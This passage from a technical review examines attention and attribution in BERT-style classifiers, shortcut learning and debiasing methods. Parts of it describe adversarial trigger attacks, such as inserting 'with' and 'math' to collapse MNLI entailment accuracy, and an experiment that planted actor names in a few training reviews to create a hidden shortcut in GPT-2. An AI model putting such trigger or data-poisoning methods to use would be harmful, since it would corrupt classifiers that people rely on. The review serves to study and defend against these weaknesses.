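The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each entry in one table by the matching entry in the other. Hao and colleagues replaced the integral with an average over 20 evenly spaced values of α, which took about a second for a 128-token text.

Integration matters because a confident classifier has gradients near zero. Suppose the probability of a label depends on a single attention weight a through σ(12a − 3), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. When a is 0.8, the probability is 0.999. The gradient is only 0.016, so multiplying it by the weight gives 0.013, as if the connection hardly mattered. But with the connection off (a = 0), the probability would be 0.047. Integrating the gradient from a = 0 to a = 0.8 gives 0.951, which is the difference between the two probabilities before rounding.

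With many connections, the scores of the whole layer add up to F(A) − F(0), because the derivative of F(αA) with respect to α is the sum of each weight multiplied by its gradient. The method therefore divides the layer's total effect among its connections, but a connection's score is not necessarily the effect of removing it. For example, if the output is 4ab and the weights a and b are both 0.5, the output is 1 and each connection gets a score of 0.5, but removing either one lowers the output by 1, to 0. The path also includes attention weights that BERT never produces in normal use, since a half-scaled row adds up to 0.5 instead of 1.

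Hao and colleagues illustrate the difference between attention weight and contribution with one head and one sentence pair from MNLI, a natural language inference dataset. BERT correctly labelled the pair a contradiction. Many of the head's largest attention weights involved [SEP], a token that marks the end of each sentence, but these connections had very low attribution scores. Connections between "don't" in the first sentence and "I know" in the second scored highest, which is close to what a person would point to.

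### Removing heads to test the scores

Because a single plausible example could be due to chance, Hao and colleagues also removed heads and measured the effect on accuracy. Removing the two heads with the highest attribution scores in every layer made accuracy collapse. Removing the other ten heads in every layer instead left accuracy at nearly 97%. Average attention weight separated important heads from unimportant ones much less clearly.

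Some caution is warranted about the 97%, which is higher than the clean accuracy that Hao and colleagues report for any label in any of their four datasets. They computed the scores for the correct label, so choosing heads by those scores may have used the answer to help the classifier reach it.

A second pruning experiment is a fairer test. Hao and colleagues ranked all 144 heads by taking each head's highest attribution score on each of 200 held-out examples and averaging these scores. On MNLI, keeping the top 10%, or about 14 heads, gave an accuracy of roughly 60%. Ranking the heads with a method that uses the gradient at only one point gave about 40%, not far above the one in three expected from guessing. The same heads tended to be important for all three tasks that compare two sentences, but different heads were important for sentiment classification.

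Predictions on ordinary text therefore depend on a fairly small number of heads, as the attention explanation requires. But 60% is well below the 82% to 85% that the full model reached on each MNLI label, so the remaining heads also contribute. The experiment also involved no attacks, and a classifier could depend on a few heads and still be robust if those heads responded sensibly to synonyms.

### Turning connections into attacks

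To connect attribution with brittleness, Hao and colleagues extracted the highest-scoring connections from 3,000 examples and inserted the words involved into other texts, in the same relative positions as in their original sentences. Each set of inserted words, or trigger, had fewer than five tokens. In one case, BERT's prediction of "contradiction" had depended mostly on the pairs "floods" and "ice", and "Iowa" and "Florida". Inserting those four words into other sentence pairs changed the predictions from "entailment" and "neutral" to "contradiction".

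In the best-known result, the words "with" and "math" cut accuracy on MNLI entailment cases from 82.87% to 0.80%. The table gives Hao and colleagues' full results, with accuracy in per cent. In MRPC, the task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and RTE is a smaller inference dataset with two labels. Each row uses different triggers.

| Dataset | Correct label | No trigger | Trigger 1 | Trigger 2 | Trigger 3 |
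|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Contradiction | 84.94 | 34.17 | 39.81 | 41.83 |
| MNLI | Entailment | 82.87 | 0.80 | 1.83 | 2.99 |
| MNLI | Neutral | 82.00 | 34.77 | 47.36 | 51.49 |
| SST-2 | Positive | 92.79 | 54.95 | 59.68 | 70.50 |
| SST-2 | Negative | 91.82 | 72.20 | 74.53 | 77.80 |
| MRPC | Equivalent | 90.32 | 29.39 | 32.62 | 36.56 |
| MRPC | Not equivalent | 72.87 | 51.94 | 55.04 | 58.91 |
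| RTE | Entailment | 72.60 | 9.59 | 11.64 | 13.70 |
| RTE | Not entailment | 65.65 | 59.54 | 62.50 | 62.60 |

The triggers damage some labels far more than others. On RTE, the three triggers lower accuracy by an average of 61 points on entailment cases, but by only about 4 on the other label. (The paper gives an average of 12.31 for the latter, which is the sum of the three drops.) These figures also don't measure overall robust accuracy, because each row shows only the label that its triggers damage. A word that pushed every prediction towards "neutral" would ruin accuracy on entailment cases but improve it on neutral ones.

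### Do the insertions change the right answer?

The labels most affected are entailment and equivalence, which are also the easiest to make false by adding a word. "A man is playing a guitar" entails "A man is making music", but it does not entail "A man is making music with math". If BERT changes its prediction to "neutral" there, the new prediction is correct. Adding a word to one of two sentences that already differ in meaning usually leaves them different.

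How much this matters for MNLI depends on where the attack inserted the words, and the paper is inconsistent about that. Its introduction says the premise, but its description of the attack says the second segment, which is normally the hypothesis. Words added to the hypothesis could undo many entailments, but words added to the premise rarely would, so in that case nearly all of the drop would be errors. The main text reports no check by human readers, so the fall to 0.80% is an upper limit on the drop caused by real mistakes.

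The sentiment triggers have a similar problem. Hao and colleagues used a word list to exclude openly emotional words, but this checked each word separately, not whole phrases. Triggers for positive reviews included the criticisms "offers little" and "but has nothing", and a review containing them may no longer be clearly positive. The triggers for negative reviews give better evidence. One consisted of "remove" and the word fragment "fies", which can hardly turn a bad review into a good one, yet accuracy fell from 91.82% to 72.20%. On MNLI, "also", "sometimes" and "S" lowered accuracy on contradictions by about 51 points. "Sometimes" can soften a claim enough to remove a contradiction, but it is unlikely to have done so in half of all cases.

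### Do the patterns match quirks in the data?

Hao and colleagues attribute the weakness of the entailment label to an association between shared words and entailment in the models' predictions, and apparently in the data, so a word that appears in only one sentence counts against that label. This is the lexical overlap shortcut, and inserting "math" would disrupt it in most sentence pairs. But the uneven results in the table are equally consistent with the insertions changing the correct answer. Inserting words that already appear in the other sentence would help distinguish the two explanations, because it would leave the overlap intact.

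The link between negation and "contradiction" that Du and colleagues described fits some triggers but not others. Inserting "never" and "but" lowered accuracy on neutral cases to 47.36%, which fits that shortcut if the newly misclassified cases were labeled contradictions. But inserting "nobody", "should" and "not" lowered accuracy on actual contradictions from 84.94% to 39.81%, and a simple rule that negation means contradiction would not have changed those predictions. The effect may depend on which sentence the words were inserted into, but the published list of triggers doesn't include their positions.

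Other triggers may have come from sound reasoning. If one sentence reports floods in Iowa and the other reports ice in Florida, the mismatch is a reasonable ground for "contradiction". But the same words are a problem if they still produce that label in an unrelated pair of sentences. High attribution scores alone therefore don't identify spurious correlations. Identifying them also requires evidence about the training data, such as how often the pattern occurs with each label.

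### Single words or pairs of words?

The attention explanation concerns relationships between tokens, but a trigger could work because of one word alone. To find out, one could insert each word separately and then both together. If F is the score of the correct label, the part of the effect that belongs to the pair is

F(both) − F(first only) − F(second only) + F(neither)

Suppose the score is 0.90 with no trigger, 0.85 with "with", 0.30 with "math" and 0.25 with both (these numbers are invented). Together the words lower the score by 0.65, which is the sum of their separate effects, 0.05 and 0.60. The interaction is therefore 0, so "math" causes nearly all of the drop and the connection between the two words adds nothing. The main text of *Self-Attention Attribution* doesn't report this comparison or one with random words.

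Its most damaging trigger for positive film reviews, [CLS] plus "nowhere", is close to a single-word test. Every input already begins with [CLS], so the trigger in effect adds one ordinary word, yet it did more harm than the two-word and three-word triggers listed below it. "Nowhere" still affects [CLS] through attention, but so does every other word. If that counts as relying on a relationship between tokens, the same explanation applies to almost every prediction BERT makes.

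However, Hao and colleagues found that a trigger's effect depended on the order of its words and their position in the sentence. Neither should matter much if each word had a fixed effect of its own. But BERT's position vectors can also give a single word a different effect in a different place.

Another approach is to shuffle the words in a sentence. *Out of Order* (2020) examines how much word order matters in language-understanding tasks. A shuffled sentence keeps its words but loses its grammar, so if a classifier gives it the same label, the classifier didn't need the grammar for that prediction. It may still have used pairs of words, because an attention head can connect "not" and "good" whether they are two words apart or twelve, and shuffling leaves both in the sentence. Shuffling can therefore show that a classifier ignores word order, but testing whether it relies on single words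 or pairs requires deleting or inserting the words individually.

### Attention and gradients on attacked text

Attribution and triggers start from connections inside the model and test whether they can cause errors. Another approach is to start from a successful attack and compare which methods find the words the attacker changed. Tuck and Verma (2026) made this comparison in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* while building a detector for attacked texts. They ran TextFooler, BERT-Attack and the character-level attack DeepWordBug against RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two close relatives of BERT, on three datasets and kept only the successful attacks.

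Their detector ranks the words of a text by importance, masks the top 20 one at a time, and measures how far the text's overall vector moves each time. A small network then decides from these movements whether someone has tampered with the text. Tuck and Verma tried four ways to choose the words:

- **Gradients** rank a word by how strongly the model's loss responds to a change in its input vector.
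- **Attention rollout** averages the heads in each layer, allows for the residual connection by mixing in an equal share of each token's own vector, and multiplies the resulting tables across all layers.
- **Grad-SAM** multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, much as Hao and colleagues do but without integrating.
- **Random choice** serves as the baseline.

The detector's average accuracy across the 18 combinations of dataset, model and attack was 77.5% with randomly selected words, 79.1% with words selected by attention rollout, 84.6% with Grad-SAM and 88.5% with gradients. Attention alone was hardly better than random selection, and combining it with gradients closed about half of the gap between attention rollout and gradients alone. In texts with one to six altered words, more than 80% of those words were among the top 20 when ranked by gradient. When ranked by attention rollout,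 fewer than 40% were in the top 20 in the most heavily altered texts.

Attention reached about 93% accuracy against character-level attacks on IMDb, but random choice did equally well, so the ranking contributed nothing. Tuck and Verma nevertheless describe attention as competitive there. Attention clearly outperformed random choice in one setting, DeepWordBug on AG's News with DeBERTa, where it scored 90.2% against 78.2% and slightly beat gradients.

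The comparison somewhat favours gradients, because a gradient estimates much the same effect that TextFooler and BERT-Attack use to choose which words to replace. Attention rollout averages all the heads, which could hide a strong connection in one of them, and it ignores the value vectors. The results are therefore evidence against using raw attention weights to find vulnerable words, but they don't rule out that a few connections cause the failures. The improvement from Grad-SAM suggests that attention is more informative when its effect on the output is taken into account.

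Another measurement by Tuck and Verma suggests the damage is less local. Masking words moved the text's vector about twice as far in attacked texts as in unaltered ones, and it hardly mattered which words they masked. The ratio was 1.93 for words chosen by gradient, 1.91 for words chosen by attention rollout and 1.88 for words chosen at random. If the instability came from a few token relationships, masking the most important words should have produced a much larger ratio than masking random ones. But they measured movement in the average of all the final token vectors, not in the label, and 20 random words from a short news item include many of the important ones anyway.

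## How a correlation in the training data becomes an attention pattern

Whether a strong connection between tokens is a fault depends on whether the classifier ought to use it, and researchers disagree about how to decide that. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest view: in a language-understanding task, no single word should predict the label. With two labels, that means

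p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5

for every word i, where y is the label and xᵢ records whether the word occurs. In film reviews, "amazing" usually goes with praise, but it can also follow "not" or be sarcastic. Gardner and colleagues count even this correlation as spurious, because a program that relies on it has learned how often reviewers use a word, and has learned little about how sentences express opinions.

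They also model how such correlations get into a dataset. Suppose someone collects reviews from a balanced pool but discards negative reviews containing "amazing" with probability r. Among the remaining reviews that contain the word, the share of positive ones is 1/(2 − r), which is 0.5 when r is 0 and 0.67 when r is 0.5. Collecting more reviews in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't change that share.

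To detect it, Gardner and colleagues compare the share p̂ of a word's n occurrences that have a given label with the share p₀ expected by chance:

z = (p̂ − p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

In a dataset with three labels, p₀ is 1/3. A word that occurs 10,000 times, 36% of them with one label, then has a z of 5.7, while a word that occurs 30 times, 60% of them with one label, has a z of only 3.1. A test of the 28,000 words in SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, used a cut-off of about 5, so a common word with a slight bias could pass while a rare word with a strong bias did not. Many words passed, including "for" and "to" for the neutral label and "there" and "near" for entailment.

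Models pick up some of these weak links. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, after fine-tuning it on SNLI. On average, ALBERT assigned a label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly tied to that label than for the 50 least tied to it. However, a classifier may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

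Eisenstein (2022) replies in *Informativeness and Invariance* that a word isn't a problem just because it correlates with a label. Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. In "the pizza was delicious", both "pizza" and "delicious" predict a positive label. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" leaves the correct label unchanged, while replacing "delicious" with "greasy" may reverse it. Eisenstein calls a label counterfactually invariant to a word if changing the word never changes the correct label. On his view, the correlations to remove are those between a label and a word it is invariant to.

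He also shows that a dataset can meet Gardner and colleagues' condition even when every important word matters. If half of the positive statements ("isn't disappointing") and half of the negative ones ("isn't great") use negation, neither the verb nor the adjective alone predicts the label, but changing either one reverses the meaning. Word counts therefore can't identify spurious correlations without some knowledge of the task.

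Negation words are a harder case than "pizza". In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) distinguish a word's probability of necessity, the chance that replacing it changes the correct label, from its probability of sufficiency, the chance that adding it produces the label. Both are low for a director's name. "Not" is often necessary for a contradiction but seldom sufficient for one, so a good classifier has to use it together with the rest of the sentence.

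A head that gives "not" a large attention weight may be doing what the task requires, and the error may arise later, when the model fails to combine "not" with its context. But the task does not require a head to change the label because of a director's name.

It is also hard to measure how much a classifier over-relies on a necessary feature, because changing the label means changing other words too. Joshi and colleagues tested BERT-base on sentence pairs that share most of their words but in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Its accuracy was 12.9% on HANS, a test set built to expose the overlap shortcut, but 82.5% on similar pairs from MNLI. The HANS pairs also require understanding grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice, so some of the failures on HANS may have little to do with overlap.

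### Planting actor names in film reviews

Names avoid this difficulty because one can swap them without changing anything else. Eisenstein gives actors' names as an example of something that shouldn't affect the sentiment of a film review. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted such names in IMDb reviews and then fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the reviews.

The researchers shortened each review to two sentences and inserted one actor's name into a few positive reviews and another's into a few negative ones. They called these the "good" and "bad" actors, though they chose the names arbitrarily. They trained four versions of the model, each with a different pair of actors, such as Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler. They then presented each test review with its original name, with the good actor's name and with the bad actor's.

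The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of the four models trained with names in 0.3% of the reviews. (The paper also prints 0.03%, but its count of 72 reviews out of 24,862 makes 0.3%.)

| Correct label | Good name | Original name | Bad name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8 | 84.1 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 33.4 | 69.9 | 87.4 |

When the name was associated with the opposite label in training, accuracy fell by 30 points on positive reviews and 36 on negative ones, an average of 33. Swapping one name for another is a word substitution that leaves the correct label unchanged, so these models fail under this substitution because they rely on the name as a shortcut.

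The effect grew steeply with the number of planted names. Averaging the paper's detailed results for the four models gives these accuracies on negative reviews:

| Share of training reviews with the name | Original name | Good name | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 75.5 | 74.8 | 0.7 |
| 0.03% | 74.9 | 73.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 78.3 | 70.4 | 7.9 |
| 0.3% | 69.9 | 33.4 | 36.5 |
| 1% | 76.8 | 3.6 | 73.3 |

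At 1%, the model misclassified nearly every review with a misleading name. The paper's text reports "every", but its detailed results show that the model classified between 1% and 7% of the negative ones correctly. Average accuracy on reviews with their original names was about 77% at both 0.3% and 1%. An ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem, because the planted names would be rare in it.

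The averages combine very different results for different names. At 0.1%, the good name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 16 points when it was Morgan Freeman and 15 when it was Cate Blanchett, but by less than 1 when it was Meryl Streep or Tom Hanks. There was only one model for each name, so the differences could be due to the names or to chance in training. An imperfect correlation also reduced accuracy. When a fifth of the reviews containing a planted name had the opposite label, accuracy at the same 0.1% frequency fell by 4 points.

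### Tracing the name through the model

To find out how the name affected the label, Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching. This is a form of the patching described earlier that also controls which later parts of the model receive the copied values. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a review with the planted name and record the difference between the scores of the two labels.
2. Run it on the same review with a random name of the same gender and the same number of tokens, and save the output of every attention head and feed-forward layer.
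3. Run the first review again, but replace the output of one component with the saved one, and let the replacement reach only a chosen destination, such as the final label scores.

If the difference between the label scores changes a lot in the third run, that component passes on the effect of the name along that path.

Eshuijs and colleagues applied this to 200 positive reviews containing the bad name. When they sent the replacements straight to the label scores, a few attention heads in the last two layers, which they named label heads, had the largest effects. The most important was head 11.2 (head 2 of the last layer, since numbering starts from zero), followed by heads 10.10 and 10.6. No feed-forward layer had much direct effect.

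They then repeated the procedure to find which earlier components acted through the value vectors of the label heads. These were mainly feed-forward layers, especially the first. Eshuijs and colleagues infer from earlier research on such layers that they add stored information about the person to the name's vector. The label heads then move label information from the name to the final token, from which GPT-2 predicts the label.

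Head 11.2 also gave planted names more attention than random names, and its output favoured one label more strongly, so both the attention weights and the content changed. When Eshuijs and colleagues patched through the label heads' keys instead of their values, they found nearly the same earlier components. So the first feed-forward layer seems to influence both how much attention the name gets and what the head takes from it.

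### Restoring the route and cutting it

Eshuijs and colleagues tested how much of the shortcut runs through the route found by patching. They put a random name in each review but copied in the route's activity from a run with the bad name. On positive reviews, accuracy was 83.1% with the random name and 63.5% with the bad one. Copying in the route's activity lowered it to 72.1%, which the paper gives as 57% of the full effect. On negative reviews, where the bad name helps, the route produced 11.4 of the 16.6 percentage points gained, or 69%. The rest of the effect must have come through other paths.

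They also switched off the label heads. In the model they tested, this cut the average loss caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6. On reviews with their original names, accuracy fell by 0.3 points for positive reviews and rose by 0.6 for negative ones. The carrier version of the attention explanation predicts these results.

Most of the remaining loss came from the good name in negative reviews, which still caused a drop of 11.3 points, compared with only 0.8 for the bad name in positive reviews. This may be because the model uses different heads for the two names. In another of the models, none of the three heads with the largest effects for the good name was among the top three for the bad name.

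The experiment gives fairly strong evidence that the training data created this shortcut, since the researchers chose the names arbitrarily and the effect grew with the number of planted reviews. Attention carried much of the names' effect to the label, but only after feed-forward layers had changed the names' vectors. The heads responded to the planted names as they had been trained to, so the results can be explained without assuming that attention is itself unstable.

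### Finding the tokens behind the label heads

Path patching is of limited use for finding unknown shortcuts, because it needs a suspect word and a neutral replacement. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore devised Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), which scores every token in a text from a single run of the model. It first selects the heads whose outputs favour one label by more than a set amount. The score of token i is then

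HTA(i) = Σₕ aᵢʰ · LD(xᵢW_VOʰ)

Here aᵢʰ is the attention weight that the final token gives token i in head h, and xᵢ is the vector of token i as it enters the layer. The matrix W_VOʰ combines the head's value and output matrices, and LD is the resulting difference between the two label scores. A token scores highly only if the head attends to it and its vector affects the label. HTA thus avoids the main weakness of raw attention weights and, unlike self-attention attribution, needs no gradients.

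Eshuijs and colleagues compared HTA with LIME, which estimates importance by running the model on many altered versions of a text. Both ranked planted names above random ones about equally well, but HTA left a wider gap between the groups' scores, which makes it easier to set a threshold. HTA also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. In a review ending "Rating: 4/10", it gave the token "10" by far the highest score, whereas LIME ranked "vampire" first.

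HTA shows where a head picks up label information, which may not be where that information came from. If a model has gathered the sentiment of a whole sentence at its full stop, HTA will give the full stop a high score. The earlier finding that language models collect sentiment at commas suggests this could happen often. A high HTA score for a name is therefore easier to interpret than a high score for punctuation.

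### From a planted name in GPT-2 to a BERT classifier

The actor names were unusually clean shortcuts because each appeared with only one label in the main experiments and was plainly irrelevant to it. Natural correlations, such as the one between "not" and contradiction, are weaker, and the words involved can also be legitimate evidence for the label, so switching off the heads that carry these correlations could do more harm.

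Eshuijs and colleagues also found that when the planted names were rarer, the route involved more components, and the most important head no longer responded differently to planted and random names. They suggest that a model dedicates specific heads to a shortcut only when the shortcut is common enough. However, at the lowest frequencies the names had little effect on accuracy, so the model may have barely learned the shortcut.

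GPT-2's left-to-right processing also limits the comparison with BERT. In "starring Morgan Freeman but I dozed off", the vector for the name contains nothing from "dozed off". Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the model decides prematurely, before it has processed the whole input. That fits the label information at the name, but not the label heads, which act at the end of the text, in the last layers, when the model has had access to every word.

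In BERT, the name could take in information from "dozed off" before [CLS] attends to either. The name's information about the label could also spread to tokens on both sides, so that blocking any single connection would not remove it. A brief search found no comparable circuit study of a BERT-style classifier from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. The closest result is the toxicity experiment described earlier, in which switching off one BERT head undid many successful attacks, but that experiment did not trace the head's behaviour to a correlation in the training data.

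Ablation can also make a head look less important than it is. Eshuijs and colleagues note, citing earlier research on language models, that later heads can compensate when earlier ones stop working. Suppose two heads can both pass on the effect of a name, but the second does so only when the first is inactive. Switching off the first would change little, even though it had been passing on the whole effect.

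Compensation is probably a small problem for head 11.2, because no attention layer comes after it. Heads in layer 10 have one attention layer above them, and heads in the middle of BERT would have several. Compensation could also partly explain the nearly unchanged accuracy on original names. The label heads may contribute to ordinary sentiment judgements, with other heads taking over when the label heads are off.

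### How training directs attention to a predictive word

The actor experiment examined models after training, so it doesn't show how the heads came to attend to the names. The mathematics of a single head suggests that the tokens' values must differ before training can move attention between them. If each value is one number, as before, token k's attention score affects the output z at the rate aₖ(vₖ − z). When all the values are equal, this rate is zero, so training doesn't move attention towards any token.

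Suppose a review has ten tokens with equal weights, and the classifier has begun to associate one of them, a name, with praise. If the name has a value of 1 and the others have 0, the output is 0.1, and raising the name's score increases the output at a rate of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. On a positive review, training will therefore raise the score, which makes the classifier depend more on the name.

In *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021), Snell, Zhong and colleagues found evidence for this order in recurrent networks with an attention layer. They trained one network with attention fixed to be equal across all words, and measured how strongly each word pointed to the correct label. In 53% of IMDb reviews, the word that received the most attention in a normally trained network was among the top 5% by the first network's measure, against about 5% expected by chance. The agreement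 was weaker on short film-review sentences, at 20% against 8% expected by chance.

They also built a task in which the network could not first learn the links between individual words. It had to copy its input, but every input contained the same 40 words in a different order, so every word occurred equally often with every output. The network sometimes failed to learn the task at all. When each input used 40 words from a pool of 60, so that some words were absent from each input, it learned the task every time.

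*Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis* (2024) finds a similar sequence in a mathematical analysis of a one-layer transformer trained to detect words that occur together. A linear layer first learns to classify the examples while the attention weights hardly change. The linear layer and the attention weights then change together, making the predictions more confident. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (2023) illustrates how attention later concentrates, using an image model in which the attention of [CLS] starts out spread across the picture and gradually settles on a few patches.

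Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, connect this process directly to word counts. They study a one-layer classifier in which [CLS] attends to the words, and a fixed vector v turns the result into a prediction. After one training step of size η, the vector of word s is approximately

Eₛ + (η/2) fₛ v

where Eₛ is its random starting vector. The number fₛ is how often the word occurs in positive texts, minus how often it occurs in negative ones, divided by the total number of tokens. The first step therefore pushes words from positive texts towards a positive prediction and words from negative texts towards a negative one. Nothing in fₛ distinguishes "delicious" from "pizza".

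Wu and colleagues then hold the word vectors fixed and train only the [CLS] vector. They assume that every text contains exactly one word that occurs with only one label, and that all its other words are equally common under both labels. If the direction of the [CLS] vector converges, the predictive word in each text must have the highest attention score, though an irrelevant word may tie with it.

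This proof's conditions are far from practice. With 1,000 texts of 100 tokens each, the first training step would need a size of at least 40 billion, and each word vector would need more than 10¹⁸⁰ entries, while BERT-base's have 768. The experiments are therefore more informative about real classifiers. On IMDb and Yelp reviews, one-layer and two-layer models gave higher attention scores to words that were more unevenly split between the labels. But Wu and colleagues removed stop words first, which excludes many of the best-known shortcuts.

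The word-count formula also doesn't fully explain the actor names. A name that occurs 72 times, always in positive reviews, has a net count of 72. A word that occurs 5,000 times in positive reviews and 3,000 times in negative ones has a net count of 2,000, so the first training step moves its vector about 28 times as far. But in the training data the name predicts the label correctly every time, and the common word does so only 62.5% of the time, so later steps can improve the fit by relying on the name. GPT-2 is trained for many steps. It also starts with vectors and attention heads from pretraining, which may already make well-known actors easy to single out.

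### Why the shortcut can come first

Other theoretical work asks what happens when a shortcut competes with the feature that a classifier should use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition under which a network initially learns the spurious feature faster:

βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ

Here βˢ and βᶜ are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and α reflects how often the spurious feature agrees with the label. At α = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the spurious feature has no advantage. At α = 0.9 the spurious feature has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature. An actor's name could easily meet this condition, because recognising it takes one or two tokens, while recognising sarcasm or a mixed opinion may take the whole review.

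*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a case that resembles Gardner and colleagues' ideal language task. The right label depends on whether two features have the same sign, so neither predicts the label alone, much as "isn't" and "great" have to be read together. A third feature agrees with the label in all but a small share λ of cases, so a classifier that uses only this feature is wrong in exactly those cases. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, favours this shortcut, as the title states.

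These theorems concern features in general, and they simplify real fine-tuning. Still, Du and colleagues report a similar pattern in practice. Reading-comprehension models learned a shortcut within the first few training iterations, and this affected how fully they later learned more reliable features. They also cite evidence that longer fine-tuning can improve performance under distribution shift, so an early shortcut may lose some of its influence.

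None of these studies tracks how BERT learns a planted shortcut during fine-tuning. Repeating the actor experiment with copies of the model saved during training would show whether the name's value vectors change before the attention weights on the name do. If they do, preventing attention from concentrating on the name might not remove the shortcut. The networks that Snell and colleagues trained with frozen, equal attention still learned which words went with which labels.

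## Removing shortcuts through the attention or through the data

Some researchers have tried to remove shortcuts by retraining the attention weights, and others by changing the training examples or how much each example counts. Much of this work concerns lexical overlap, a shortcut in which a classifier judges that two sentences agree because they share words.

### Test sets without the usual cues

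"The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", although the second sentence uses only words from the first. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) give this example in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* and explain why a classifier might get it wrong. They searched MNLI's training data for pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The premise entailed the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs and did not in 261, so always answering "entailment" would be right for 89% of them. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise only, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier could handle those with the negation shortcut, without learning anything about word order.

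McCoy and colleagues then built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs made from templates. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but only half follow from it. A classifier that always answers "entailment" therefore scores 50%, and a score of 60% can mean 100% on the entailed pairs and 20% on the others.

BERT got nearly all the entailed pairs right and did far worse than chance on the rest. Its accuracy was 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object. SPINN, an older network that combines phrases along a parse tree and has no self-attention, also failed on most of the misleading pairs. A model can therefore learn this shortcut without self-attention, as the carrier version of the attention explanation predicts.

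PAWS applies the same idea to paraphrases. QQP, a set of question pairs from the website Quora, contains few pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning. PAWS consists largely of such pairs. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) quote one in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*: "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

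FEVER-Symmetric removes a different cue, the wording of the claim. In FEVER, the classifier decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim, but the wording of some claims is enough to predict the label. FEVER-Symmetric pairs each claim with both supporting and refuting evidence, so the label can't be predicted from the claim alone.

### Subtracting a biased model's attention

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Natural Language Understanding with Residual Attention Debiasing*, tried to remove these shortcuts from the attention weights. Their method, READ, trains a main model together with a deliberately biased one. The biased model uses only the lower layers of BERT and its own output layer, because lower layers mostly capture surface features such as shared words. During training, READ multiplies the two models' predictions:

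pₑ ∝ p_b p_m

Here p_b is the biased model's prediction, p_m is the main model's, and p_e is the combined prediction that training compares with the correct label. Suppose the biased model gives an overlapping pair a 0.9 chance of entailment, while the main model gives each of two labels 0.5. The combined prediction for entailment is then 0.9. The error is 0.1 if that label is correct and 0.9 if it is wrong, so the training signal to the main model is nine times as strong when the label is wrong. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs where the shortcut fails.

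READ treats attention in a similar way. In some layers, the two models share the incoming token vectors and the value matrices but have separate query and key matrices, so each computes its own attention weights. While training the main model, READ mixes the two sets of weights:

aₑ = (1 − α)a_m + αa_b

The main model's attention weights are a_m, the biased model's are a_b, and α is 0.1. The biased model learns a_b from its own errors, and errors in the combined prediction can't change it. Since the mixture already includes the biased attention, the main model only has to learn what is missing. At test time, READ discards the biased part and uses only the main model's attention a_m and prediction p_m.

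Rearranging the formula shows how large this correction is:

a_m − aₑ = (α/(1 − α))(aₑ − a_b)

With α at 0.1, the subtraction is mild. The main attention differs from the mixture by a ninth of the gap between the mixture and the biased attention. If the mixture gives a token a weight of 0.50 and the biased model gives it 0.80, the main model gives it about 0.47. Training can also change the mixture itself, so the total change may be larger.

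The table shows Wang and colleagues' results in per cent. The QQP and PAWS figures are F1 scores and the rest are accuracies. Reweighting and End2End are earlier methods that do not target attention. Reweighting gives less weight to training examples that are easy for a biased model. End2End trains a biased model on the lower layers, reweights examples, and adds noise to the vectors inside the network.

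| Method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.8 | 60.2 | 87.0 | 57.7 | 88.4 | 44.0 |
| Reweighting | 83.5 | 69.2 | – | – | – | – |
| End2End | 83.2 | 71.2 | 86.9 | 63.8 | – | – |
| READ, main prediction | 79.6 | 73.1 | 79.2 | 68.7 | 84.5 | 46.7 |
| READ, combined prediction | 83.6 | 64.8 | 84.3 | 55.3 | 87.7 | 44.8 |

READ raised accuracy on HANS by 12.9 points and on FEVER-Symmetric by 11.0. If both models got every entailed pair in HANS right, READ got about 46% of the misleading pairs right and BERT about 20%. The gain on PAWS was only 2.7 points, with a standard deviation of 1.7 across five training runs. READ also lost 5.2 points on MNLI and 7.8 on FEVER. The shortcuts work on most ordinary test pairs, so a classifier that stops using them can lose accuracy there. Multiplying the biased prediction back in recovered most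 of the losses but removed most of the gains.

### How much of READ's gain comes from attention?

End2End improved by 11.0 points on HANS without targeting attention, compared with 12.9 for READ, and it lost only 1.6 points on MNLI. READ's advantage was larger on FEVER-Symmetric, at 4.9 points, but End2End lost almost nothing on ordinary FEVER. The main text doesn't report results for READ without its attention step, so it is unknown how much that step contributes. Most of the improvement on HANS could come from combining the predictions.

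Better pretraining can help as much as READ. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, which has the same architecture as BERT-base but was pretrained on about ten times as much text. With no correction for shortcuts, it scored 74.1% on HANS and 87.4% on MNLI, higher than READ on both. They fine-tuned for up to 20 passes through the data, four times as many as Wang and colleagues, so some of the difference may come from longer fine-tuning.

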